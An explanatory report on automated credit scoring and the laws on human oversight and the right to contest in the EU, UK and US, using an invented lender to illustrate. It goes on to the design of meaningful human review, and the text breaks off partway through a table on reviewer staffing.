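# Human oversight and the right to contest in automated credit decisions, and how to rebuild both when a model is put to a new use

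## How a lender makes an automated credit decision

Credit scoring is the use of statistics about past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fall behind on a loan. The practice goes back to the 1940s or earlier, according to OCC (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. Lenders now use scores to approve, refuse and price most kinds of consumer credit, and in parts of the market no employee looks at the application at all. Upstart, an American company that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that it fully automates more than 90% of its loans, with no human intervention on its own part. (That is a share of loans made, so it leaves out the people who applied and got nothing.)

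Large European banks say they keep more people in the process. In 2025 supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The European Central Bank's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), reports that the models support human decisions except on small retail loans, which banks often automate. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from such a small sample.

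An automated credit decision grants, refuses, limits or changes credit based wholly or mainly on a computer's output. The law in many places requires two safeguards. The first is human oversight, the arrangements by which people understand, check, correct or stop these decisions. The second is the applicant's right to challenge a decision by asking the lender to explain it, reconsider it and change it if it was wrong.

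### From the form to the outcome

This section uses an invented lender, with made-up figures, that makes 36-month personal loans and receives 100,000 applications a year. An applicant fills in a form with the amount wanted, income, job and address. The lender's software then requests a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, and checks the applicant's identity and income. Other models may run at this stage. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the American nonprofit drew up with several large banks, lists fraud models and models that estimate income when the lender can't verify it directly.

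The credit model then turns the applicant's data into an estimate of the chance of default. Its usual inputs from the bureau file are payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and recent applications for new credit. In the simplest kind of model, a scorecard, each answer earns points and the total is the score. The banks in the European workshops mostly used models that combine the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts applicants through a series of splits, such as whether they have more than two recent late payments. Singh and colleagues report that none of those banks let a model keep learning after deployment, so the same data should produce the same score until the lender installs a new version.

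The lender then applies its own rules. It may refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever the score, and FinRegLab notes that some lenders apply such screens first, so their own credit models never score the applicants screened out. The lender compares everyone else's score with its cut-offs, which are the scores below which it refuses an application or above which it approves one. In FinRegLab's illustration, a lender approves applicants who score 700 or higher, refuses those below 600 and looks further at those in between. An application with a score of 640 becomes a referral, meaning that it goes to a reviewer, an employee who examines it and can change the outcome.

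Besides using a middle band, lenders can produce referrals by using two scores at once. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, also describes lenders that use one score from the application and one from the bureau. They give credit to applicants who pass both and decline those who fail both. If an applicant passes only one, the result is unclear, and the lender has to settle it by looking at past losses for that combination.

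Management sets the cut-off as a business decision, weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad loans. A cut-off of 600 is not a statistical boundary between people who repay and people who don't. A lender willing to take more risk can lower it without changing the model.

An approval usually carries a price and an amount as well, and the score often helps to set them. FinRegLab's example is a mortgage at 6% for a borrower with a score of 760 and at 6.7% for one with 660. A refusal leads to a notice, and an applicant who disagrees can then challenge it. For the invented lender a year looks like this:

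| Stage | Number per year |
|---|---|
| Applications | 100,000 |
| Automatic approvals | 55,000 |
| Referrals to a reviewer | 15,000 |
| Automatic refusals | 30,000 |
| Challenges to automatic refusals | 900 |
| Successful challenges | 180 |

So 85,000 people get an answer that no employee has looked at. Of the 30,000 who are refused automatically, 3% challenge the refusal, and one challenge in five succeeds. These numbers aren't enough to work out the error rate. Dividing the 180 successful challenges by 30,000 gives 0.6%, but that assumes every unchallenged refusal was correct. Applying the one-in-five rate to all 30,000 gives 6,000 wrong refusals, but that assumes the people who challenged are typical of those who didn't. The true figure could be far from either.

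### What a default prediction is

The invented lender's model predicts serious arrears within 12 months of the loan. Lenders commonly count about three months of missed payments as serious, though definitions vary. An estimate of 5% means that about five of every 100 borrowers with similar data will get into serious arrears in that period, but it doesn't identify which five. If a lender refuses everyone whose estimated chance is above 20%, roughly four in five of the people refused just above that cut-off would have avoided serious arrears, even when the model is working perfectly.

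Most scores only rank people by risk. To estimate the arrears rate for each score, analysts calibrate it against how often past borrowers with that score fell into arrears. Those rates change with the economy, so a cut-off that produced acceptable losses in a good year can produce much worse ones in a recession, even if the score still ranks borrowers correctly.

Developers build the model from a sample of old accounts. They label each account good or bad, then search the data for characteristics that separate the two groups. The FDIC gives 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants as a normal minimum. The choice of sample and labels ties the prediction to a particular kind of loan and group of people. For instance, a 12-month window doesn't cover months 13 to 36 of the invented lender's loans. The widely used FICO scores, which US credit bureaus supply to lenders,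 rank people by their likelihood of serious repayment trouble over 24 months.

Whether a credit model works depends on the applicants as much as on the loan. The same fact can mean different things for different borrowers. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed credit card payment, which may be a much weaker warning if the person rarely uses the card than if they use it all the time. A model learns the relationships that hold in the population it was fitted to, and these may be weaker or even reversed in another. This is why the FDIC holds that banks lending to subprime borrowers (those with damaged or weak credit records) shouldn't rely on models developed solely on prime borrowers. In 1997, OCC examiners were already finding banks that had applied scoring models to products, applicants or regions the models weren't developed for, without verifying that they worked there.

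### The refused applicant's missing record

A year after lending, the invented lender knows which borrowers paid, but not whether the people it refused would have paid, because they never had the loan. Some of the 180 people who successfully challenged a refusal may go on to borrow, and the data will then include their repayments. The lender will never have repayment records for at least 29,820 of the 30,000 automatic refusals.

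The size of the resulting distortion is hard to measure because doing so means lending to people the lender would rather refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that did this by approving 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. Of the loans Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way, 39% went at least three months into arrears, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

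Those default rates are exceptional and shouldn't be applied to an ordinary personal loan. The bias should also be smaller at a lender that accepts more of its applicants. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the gap between performance on accepted applicants and performance on all applicants widened as the acceptance rate fell. The invented lender approves 55% of applicants before any reviewer has seen a file, so its bias is probably milder, but it has no random sample to measure it with.

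The missing records also make the model look better than it is when the lender tests it. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how well their model ranked people using the AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's true AUC in the random group was about 0.80. Estimates made from accepted loans alone were off by about 0.12 and tended to be too high. The error fell to about 0.01 when the researchers added the refused applicants back in. They drew an outcome for each one at random, using the probability implied by an earlier score, and averaged the results over many draws.

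Lenders have also long tried to fill the gap in the training data through reject inference, which means making assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved and training on those. The results are modest. The best method that Kozodoi and colleagues tried raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. The crudest, which assumes every refusal was correct and treats all refused applicants as defaulters, lowered it to 0.668.

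Wrongful refusals are harder to detect than wrongful approvals. If the model approves people who can't pay, the lender sees it in the arrears figures within a year or so. The lender's accounts don't reveal when the model has refused people who would have paid, and only the people it turned away are in a position to object. A reviewer can establish that the data behind a refusal were wrong or that the lender misapplied a rule, but can only estimate whether the applicant would have repaid.

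### The model and the decision system around it

The credit model produces an estimate from data, and the decision system turns that estimate into an outcome for the applicant. The decision system includes the data feeds, the lending rules, the cut-offs, the referral queue, the reviewers and their authority, the wording of the notices, and the procedure for challenges. Two applicants with identical scores can get different answers because one had a bankruptcy. An applicant can also be refused without the credit model playing any part. FinRegLab cautions that testing a scoring model in isolation won't show how far other rules and processes limit or override its effects.

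A lender can run the model on applications for a different loan with fairly little technical work, but the rest of the process is harder to transfer. Managers chose the cut-offs based on the revenue and losses of the 36-month loan, reviewers learned to recognise the cases that go wrong with that loan, and the reasons in the notices refer to its rules. If the lender moves only the model, it still produces plausible numbers, which is a large part of the danger.

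### Where people enter

People can affect the outcome at four points. First, they design the system, choosing what the model predicts, which rules apply and where the cut-offs sit. At the invented lender, those choices affect all 100,000 applicants. Second, reviewers decide the 15,000 referrals one at a time. Third, they decide the 900 challenges, when they also have the applicant's response to the first decision. Fourth, staff review results in bulk, looking at approval rates, overrides (human decisions that differ from what the score and rules would have produced) and arrears. One simple bulk test in the FDIC manual compares arrears across score bands. Arrears should rise steadily as the scores get riskier, and if they don't, something is wrong with the model or its data.

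Lenders disagree on what counts as having a "human in the loop". The ECB found that at some of the banks in its workshops, the phrase meant only that someone would explain a credit decision to a customer who asked. An employee who can explain a refusal but can't change it provides very little oversight in the sense used here.

Automated credit decisions need both human oversight and a right to contest because different errors take different knowledge to correct. A lender's analysts can see a pattern of model errors across thousands of files, which no single applicant can see. The data can also be wrong. The FDIC explains that if a bank fails to report a customer's credit limit to the bureau, the scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. Suppose someone has a limit of 5,000, has never owed more than 1,000, and owes 900 today. They are using 18% of their credit, but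 the model calculates 90%, and their score drops. An analyst might notice this if it happened to everyone with an account at that bank, but a customer who was refused credit and given a clear reason could notice it at once.

Some facts are not in the file. Traditional scoring models don't typically use rent or utility payments, and FinRegLab estimates that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history. Someone who has paid the rent on time for ten years may have good evidence of reliability that the lender has never asked for. Missing information can also help an applicant. Someone who lost a job last week still has last month's excellent credit record and has no reason to challenge an approval.

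## Finding out which duties apply to a decision

Most of the law on automated lending applies to individual decisions, so a lender can't work out its duties just once for each model. Two people scored by the same software on the same day can have different rights because one lives in Dublin and the other in Manchester, or because a reviewer read only one of their files.

In most cases, six facts determine which duties apply: where the applicant lives, whether they are borrowing as a consumer or for a business, what kind of loan it is, who produced the score or report behind the outcome, what any employee did before the applicant got an answer, and the date. The date needs particular care because a compliance manual from 2025 is out of date on four points. During 2026 the UK replaced its rules on automated decisions, the US amended its main regulation on credit discrimination, the EU postponed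 its rules for high-risk AI, and a new EU directive on consumer credit began to apply.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the invented lender's applicants lived in the EU, Article 22 would clearly cover its 30,000 automatic refusals.

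Its 55,000 automatic approvals very probably would too. The wording isn't limited to refusals, and an approval leads to a contract, which is a legal effect. Lenders can easily overlook this because people who get the loan rarely complain. But someone approved at a high price, or for half the amount they wanted, may have as much reason to object as someone refused.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that it prohibits in principle the automated decisions it covers, so a lender can break it even if no applicant invokes it. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. In each case, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of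 view and contest the decision. A lender may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in an automated decision only on much narrower grounds.

The contract exception is the obvious one for a lender, but it depends on whether automation is "necessary". A lender that promises an answer in seconds to 100,000 applicants a year can argue that it couldn't offer that loan any other way. The counter-argument is that its reviewers already read 15,000 files, so it automates the rest because that is cheaper. Consent is also hard to rely on, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and an applicant who can't get the loan without agreeing has little choice. A lender should write down which exception it relies on and why before it switches the system on.

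### SCHUFA and the person who follows the score

The same case also settled what happens when a computer produces the score and a person at a different company makes the decision. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score for each consumer. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

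Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered that it is if the lender that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

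The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the bureau wouldn't have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information. Treating the score itself as the decision puts the duty on the bureau, which knows how it calculated the score.

A credit decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because a bank employee reads the score before refusing the loan. If the employee nearly always does what the score implies, the score has already settled the outcome, and on the court's reasoning the score is the decision.

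The court didn't give a percentage for "nearly always." An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about refusals. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only an input at another. A bureau can't tell which from its own records, so a lender that buys scores should expect the bureau to ask how it uses them.

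It is safer to assume that an in-house score can also be a decision if reviewers merely follow it. The court's broad reading of "decision" in SCHUFA rests on the score's determining role, which doesn't depend on who owns the model. The judgment concerned three parties, and the invented lender has its own model, so there is no gap of the kind that worried the court. A lender might argue on that basis that SCHUFA has no bearing on an in-house score, but that seems a weak argument to rely on.

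The lender can check in its own data whether the score is deciding the referred cases. At the invented lender, referrals come without a recommended answer, which helps reviewers decide for themselves. But if they refuse 97 of every 100 referrals in the lower half of the middle band and approve 97 of every 100 in the upper half, the score is deciding those cases, whatever the procedure manual calls them. If reviewers refuse about half in each part, for reasons they found in the file, the score isn't deciding them. Results in between are harder to interpret, because reviewers can also agree with a model for good reasons.

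So Article 22 would cover 85,000 of the invented lender's decisions a year, and whether it covers the 15,000 referrals depends on how the reviewers behave.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans in the EU, the argument about referrals now matters much less. Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention wherever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The provision omits the word "solely", so even if a reviewer spent an hour on the file after software calculated a score, the consumer can still ask for an explanation, put their own view and request a review.

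This right would therefore apply to all 100,000 of the invented lender's applications, including referrals. It covers approvals too, because it depends on how the lender assessed the consumer, not on the result. If the lender refuses credit, Article 18(9) also requires it to tell the consumer without delay and, where applicable, to mention the automated processing, the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

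The directive is narrower than the GDPR in other ways. It protects only consumers, so a plumber borrowing for a work van has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which have their own directive. The duty in Article 18(8) falls on the creditor alone, so a bureau in SCHUFA's position is bound by the GDPR, while the lender is bound by both laws.

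A directive binds member states, which must then write it into national law. The lender's duty is in the Irish or Spanish statute, so that is the text to read. If a country misses the deadline for doing so, a consumer there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private lender.

### The AI Act's later start

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and it binds both the company that develops a system and the company that uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. Under point 5(b) of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless it is for detecting financial fraud. This covers the invented lender's credit model but not its fraud model. The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk label if they do only minor preparatory work, but it never exempts a system that profiles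 people, as a credit model does.

The Act defines AI by a system's ability to infer from its inputs how to generate an output. A model made of many decision trees fits that definition, but it is debatable whether a simple points scorecard does.

The high-risk duties, which include human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also clarified that a system lawfully in service before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The invented lender could therefore run its present model into 2028 and beyond without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. But few lenders keep a credit model unchanged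 for long, and each new version will raise the question of whether the change is significant.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The EU did not postpone this article, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which the article depends on. The natural reading is that Article 86 does not apply until those rules do. If that reading is wrong, a lender that already explains its decisions under the GDPR and the directive faces little risk.

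### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles aren't retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal from January 2026.

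A British lender can now automate a credit decision without relying on an exception, provided it has safeguards that inform the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It still can't base a solely automated decision on sensitive data unless it meets strict conditions, and it can't use "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, for such a decision.

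The safeguards apply to a significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act's parallel rules for the police cover only decisions with an adverse effect, but the general rules have no such limit, so automatic approvals are again in scope. Anyone judging whether the human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, but this requirement raises much the same question about a reviewer who follows the score.

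The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave its first detailed reading of the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, human involvement is meaningful only if a person with the authority and training to change the decision is involved in every case, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks and having designed the system don't count. In one example, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO treats that as lacking meaningful human involvement, so a lender can't use its challenge procedure to argue that the original decision wasn't automated.

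The draft is unclear about some lending rules. The ICO says a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making its own decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. A lender might say the same of a rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, though checking someone's financial history is much closer to evaluating the person than checking a type of card is. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they can confidently separate those with significant effects from the rest. This is also cheaper for a lender than sorting its refusals by cause and running two procedures.

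This guidance is still a draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the test for when these duties apply may change.

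British lenders also face a separate duty to have a procedure for data protection complaints, which was due to start on 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). It applies to organisations generally, whether or not they use automation.

### The United States

In US federal law the trigger is the refusal, whoever or whatever made it. Two statutes from the 1970s do most of the work.

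The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires creditors to give refused applicants the reasons. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), contains the detailed rules. Creditors must send an adverse action notice for refusals and for some worse terms, such as an unfavourable change to an existing account. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, notes that the Act covers business credit as well as consumer credit, though the notice rules for businesses differ somewhat. A firm that regularly takes part in credit decisions can be a creditor even if another company lends the money.

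When a lender refuses a consumer, or takes other adverse action, wholly or partly because of a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant which bureau supplied the report. The applicant can dispute errors with that bureau, which has to investigate. The lender wouldn't have this duty if it had refused the same person purely because of the income on the application form.

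Neither statute gives a general right to human review. An American applicant can learn the reasons for a refusal and have a wrong bureau entry corrected, but the lender may let the refusal stand without any employee having looked at the file.

The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, meaning neutrally worded policies that harm a protected group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These changes may affect how much effort lenders put into testing their models for unequal effects, but none concerns the adverse action notice, so applicants have the same right to reasons as before.

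Two lawsuits challenge the amendments. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the plaintiffs in Washington didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, and written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027. Other groups sued in Massachusetts in October. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reported in November that the amended rule was still in effect.

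Older guidance needs the same check. In Circular 2022-03, on adverse action notices for decisions that use complex algorithms, the CFPB said that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. That circular is one of the 67 guidance documents withdrawn in May 2025, which are listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), didn't dispute the content of any of them. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it survived, and the lender has lost only the CFPB's explanation of how that duty applies to machine learning.

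Some states go further. California's privacy agency has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, including lending. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data already covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws, so the rules may apply to little of the data in an ordinary loan application. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in consequential decisions, including lending, and in 2025 delayed its start to 30 June 2026. Critics were still pressing for a rewrite after the delay, so a lender with applicants in Colorado should check the statute as it stands on the day of the decision rather than rely on a summary from 2024 or 2025.

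### One refusal in three places

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 someone asks the invented lender for a loan of 8,000 in the local currency, over 36 months, for a new kitchen. The software pulls a credit bureau file and the model returns a score of 585. The lender's cut-off is 600, so the system refuses the application within a minute. No employee sees the application, and the decision uses no sensitive data.

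If the applicant lives in Dublin, Article 22 of the GDPR applies because the refusal is a decision made without human involvement, and the recitals mention this kind of refusal. The lender has to show that an exception covers it, probably the one for contracts. The Consumer Credit Directive also applies, through Irish law, because this is a modest consumer loan and the decision came after 20 November. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The bureau did not make a decision under SCHUFA, because it supplied a file and the lender's model produced the score.

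If the applicant is in Manchester, the lender doesn't need an exception, but it must provide all the safeguards in Article 22C. If the applicant is in Ohio, the federal duties apply whether or not the decision was automated. The lender must send an adverse action notice because it refused credit, and the credit reporting notice too if anything in the bureau's report contributed to the refusal.

If the same applicant scores 640, the file goes to a reviewer, who reads it, asks for two payslips and refuses. In Dublin, Article 22 probably no longer applies, provided that this lender's reviewers do in practice depart from what the score suggests. The directive still applies, and the applicant can still ask for a human review even though a person has already decided. In Manchester, the right to contest under Article 22C depends on whether the reviewer's involvement was meaningful, so the lender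 needs a record of what the reviewer did. In Ohio, the lender's duties are the same as at the applicant's earlier score.

The lender would probably do better to apply the widest procedure to everyone in a country, and keep the classification for its records, than to build a separate procedure for each of these cases. An employee who answers the phone can't be expected to know whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

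### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who is bound | Right given | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Lender; credit bureau if its score plays the determining role | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and to contest | 25 May 2018 |
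| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Creditor, through national law | Explanation, a chance to give one's view, and review of the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Annex III point 5(b) | AI system intended to assess people's creditworthiness or score them | Developer and user of the system | Mainly duties on the system, including human oversight | 2 December 2027; systems already in service only after a significant design change |
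| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Lender, as controller of the data | Information, representations, human intervention, and to contest | 5 February 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or other adverse action, automated or not | Creditors, for consumer and business credit | Reasons; no general right to human review | 1970s; amended regulation since 21 July 2026 |
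| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Adverse action based wholly or partly on a credit bureau's report | Lender for the notice; bureau for disputes | Notice, and correction of errors in the file | 1970s |

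## Designing human review that can change the outcome

Two reviewers at the invented lender can treat the same referral differently. One opens the file, sees that the income on the form doesn't match the payslips, and asks the applicant about it before deciding. The other sees a score of 620, near the bottom of the middle band, and clicks "refuse". The lender records both as human decisions, but only the first reviewer could have reached an answer that the score didn't already imply.

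*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, reports that most employers using hiring software thought it only supported managers' decisions, while the evidence suggested that managers often just applied its scores. In one case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. Loan reviewers with a long queue face a similar temptation, because higher-scoring files are more likely to bring in new business.

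Getting human review wrong can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes an €825 million fine on Uber, the ride-hailing company, to automated decisions under Article 22.

### What makes a review real

Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, a reviewer should have authority and training, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. Together with older guidance, this gives five conditions: authority, competence, access to the relevant data, time, and independence from the score.

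An earlier ICO post on the subject quotes the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, as requiring a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision. If a reviewer can refuse alone but needs a manager's signature to approve a low-scoring applicant, refusing is always easier. Fear also pushes reviewers towards refusal. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Suppose the invented lender cut a reviewer's bonus whenever an applicant they had approved fell into arrears. It could never make a matching deduction for refusing applicants who would have repaid, so reviewers would soon learn to refuse.

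Besides having experience in lending, a competent reviewer should know that the invented lender's score estimates the chance of serious arrears within 12 months, that most people just below the cut-off would have repaid, and which data errors are most common.

Access means that reviewers can see the form, the bureau file and the main influences on the score, and can ask the applicant for more information. Providing this is becoming harder as lenders start to use AI agents, which gather documents and carry out several steps by themselves. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) argues that approval "becomes performative" when nobody can follow or reproduce how an agent reached its decision. Han considers the decision to remain with the reviewer if the agent only summarises the file. That seems a little generous, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what it left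 out. The original documents should be one click away, and reviewers should open them.

None of this guidance sets a minimum review time, but a reviewer without time to read the file can't meet any of the other conditions. Time is also the easiest condition to check. If the typical referral is open on a reviewer's screen for 40 seconds, reviewers are not spending long enough to read the file.

Reviewers can be independent and still agree with the score. In 2019 the ICO said that they should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not "routinely" apply it. Data Protection Report adds that regular monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree and can't demonstrate that they made a genuine assessment. Routine agreement alone isn't enough to flag a reviewer, because careful reviewers will often agree with a good model.

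### What the AI Act asks of builders and users

When the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027, Article 14 will require builders to design credit models so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The builder can put them into the system or specify them for the lender to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the current text.

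The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any case. They must also be able to stop the system "in a safe state". For a credit model, that should mean holding applications until someone can deal with them. Refusing everyone while the model is off would be safe only for the lender. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm results, but only for remote biometric identification, so one reviewer per loan file is enough.

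Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. A lender could arguably meet this requirement with a training slide, but reviewers who have seen it may keep following the score. Article 14's requirement that people oversee the system "effectively" is harder to meet, because a lender can't show that oversight is effective without some evidence of the errors its reviewers catch.

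Article 26 sets out the duties of the company using the system. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, summarises Article 26(2) as a duty to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. The Act also requires the company to give them the necessary support. The hypothetical lender both builds and uses its model, so it will have the duties of both roles. A lender that buys a model can expect the vendor to supply the override button and the explanation screen, but only the lender can hire enough reviewers and authorise them to use the button.

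### Why reviewers follow scores, and why they ignore them

Automation bias is closely related to anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. A reviewer who sees a score of 615 before opening the file may read an ordinary gap in employment as a warning sign, but consider the same gap harmless after seeing 685. Anchoring can affect people who work hard and believe they are making up their own minds.

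The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or ignoring a useful recommendation because it came from a machine. Many studies have found both errors. Ben Green and Yiling Chen's 2019 experiments are often cited for the finding that people struggle to judge a model's accuracy or their own.

The most relevant large experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as loan applicants. To create loans with known outcomes, they had each applicant play a trust game. The applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300, and could then send any amount back to the lender. On average,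 applicants returned 108 units. A separate arithmetic task stood in for a job.

The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it gave men and Germans higher scores. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. For lending, the generic model was 92% accurate and the fair one 85%, but the researchers had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

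In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work alone, 474 to see grades from the fair model and 477 to see grades from the generic model. Participants who saw grades knew which kind of model produced them, and the researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned money according to how much one of their chosen applicants had paid back.

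The participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one.

Gaudeul and colleagues read this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory model still changed the results. Participants working alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against women with the generic one, which also tilted choices against Italians. A model can have a weak influence on each choice and still clearly affect the total, because small pushes in the same direction add up over thousands of decisions. A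 lender's reviewers could therefore overrule the score constantly and still pass on its bias.

The participants' own preferences also mattered, by about the same amount with or without a model. The results showed both human and model bias, with no sign that review cancelled out either. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

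The experiment is a limited guide to a referral queue. Choosing between two strangers for an average payment of €4.40 is unlike deciding whether one person gets 8,000 for a kitchen, and participants had no documents to check and nobody to call. Their pay also depended on repayment, so following the discriminatory model could be profitable. The 55% figure doesn't belong in a business case. The finding that also applies to a referral queue is that telling professionals a model may discriminate didn't make them rely on it less than on a fair one.

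In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The longer report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. A lender can provide complete performance data only for the loans its reviewers approved.

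### Which files people should read

A lender can send every application to a person, send only the uncertain ones, or send a random sample. The invented lender would need very different numbers of staff for each, at 12 minutes a file and 1,500 working hours a year per reviewer:

| Design | Files a year | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 100,000 | 20,000 | 13.3 |
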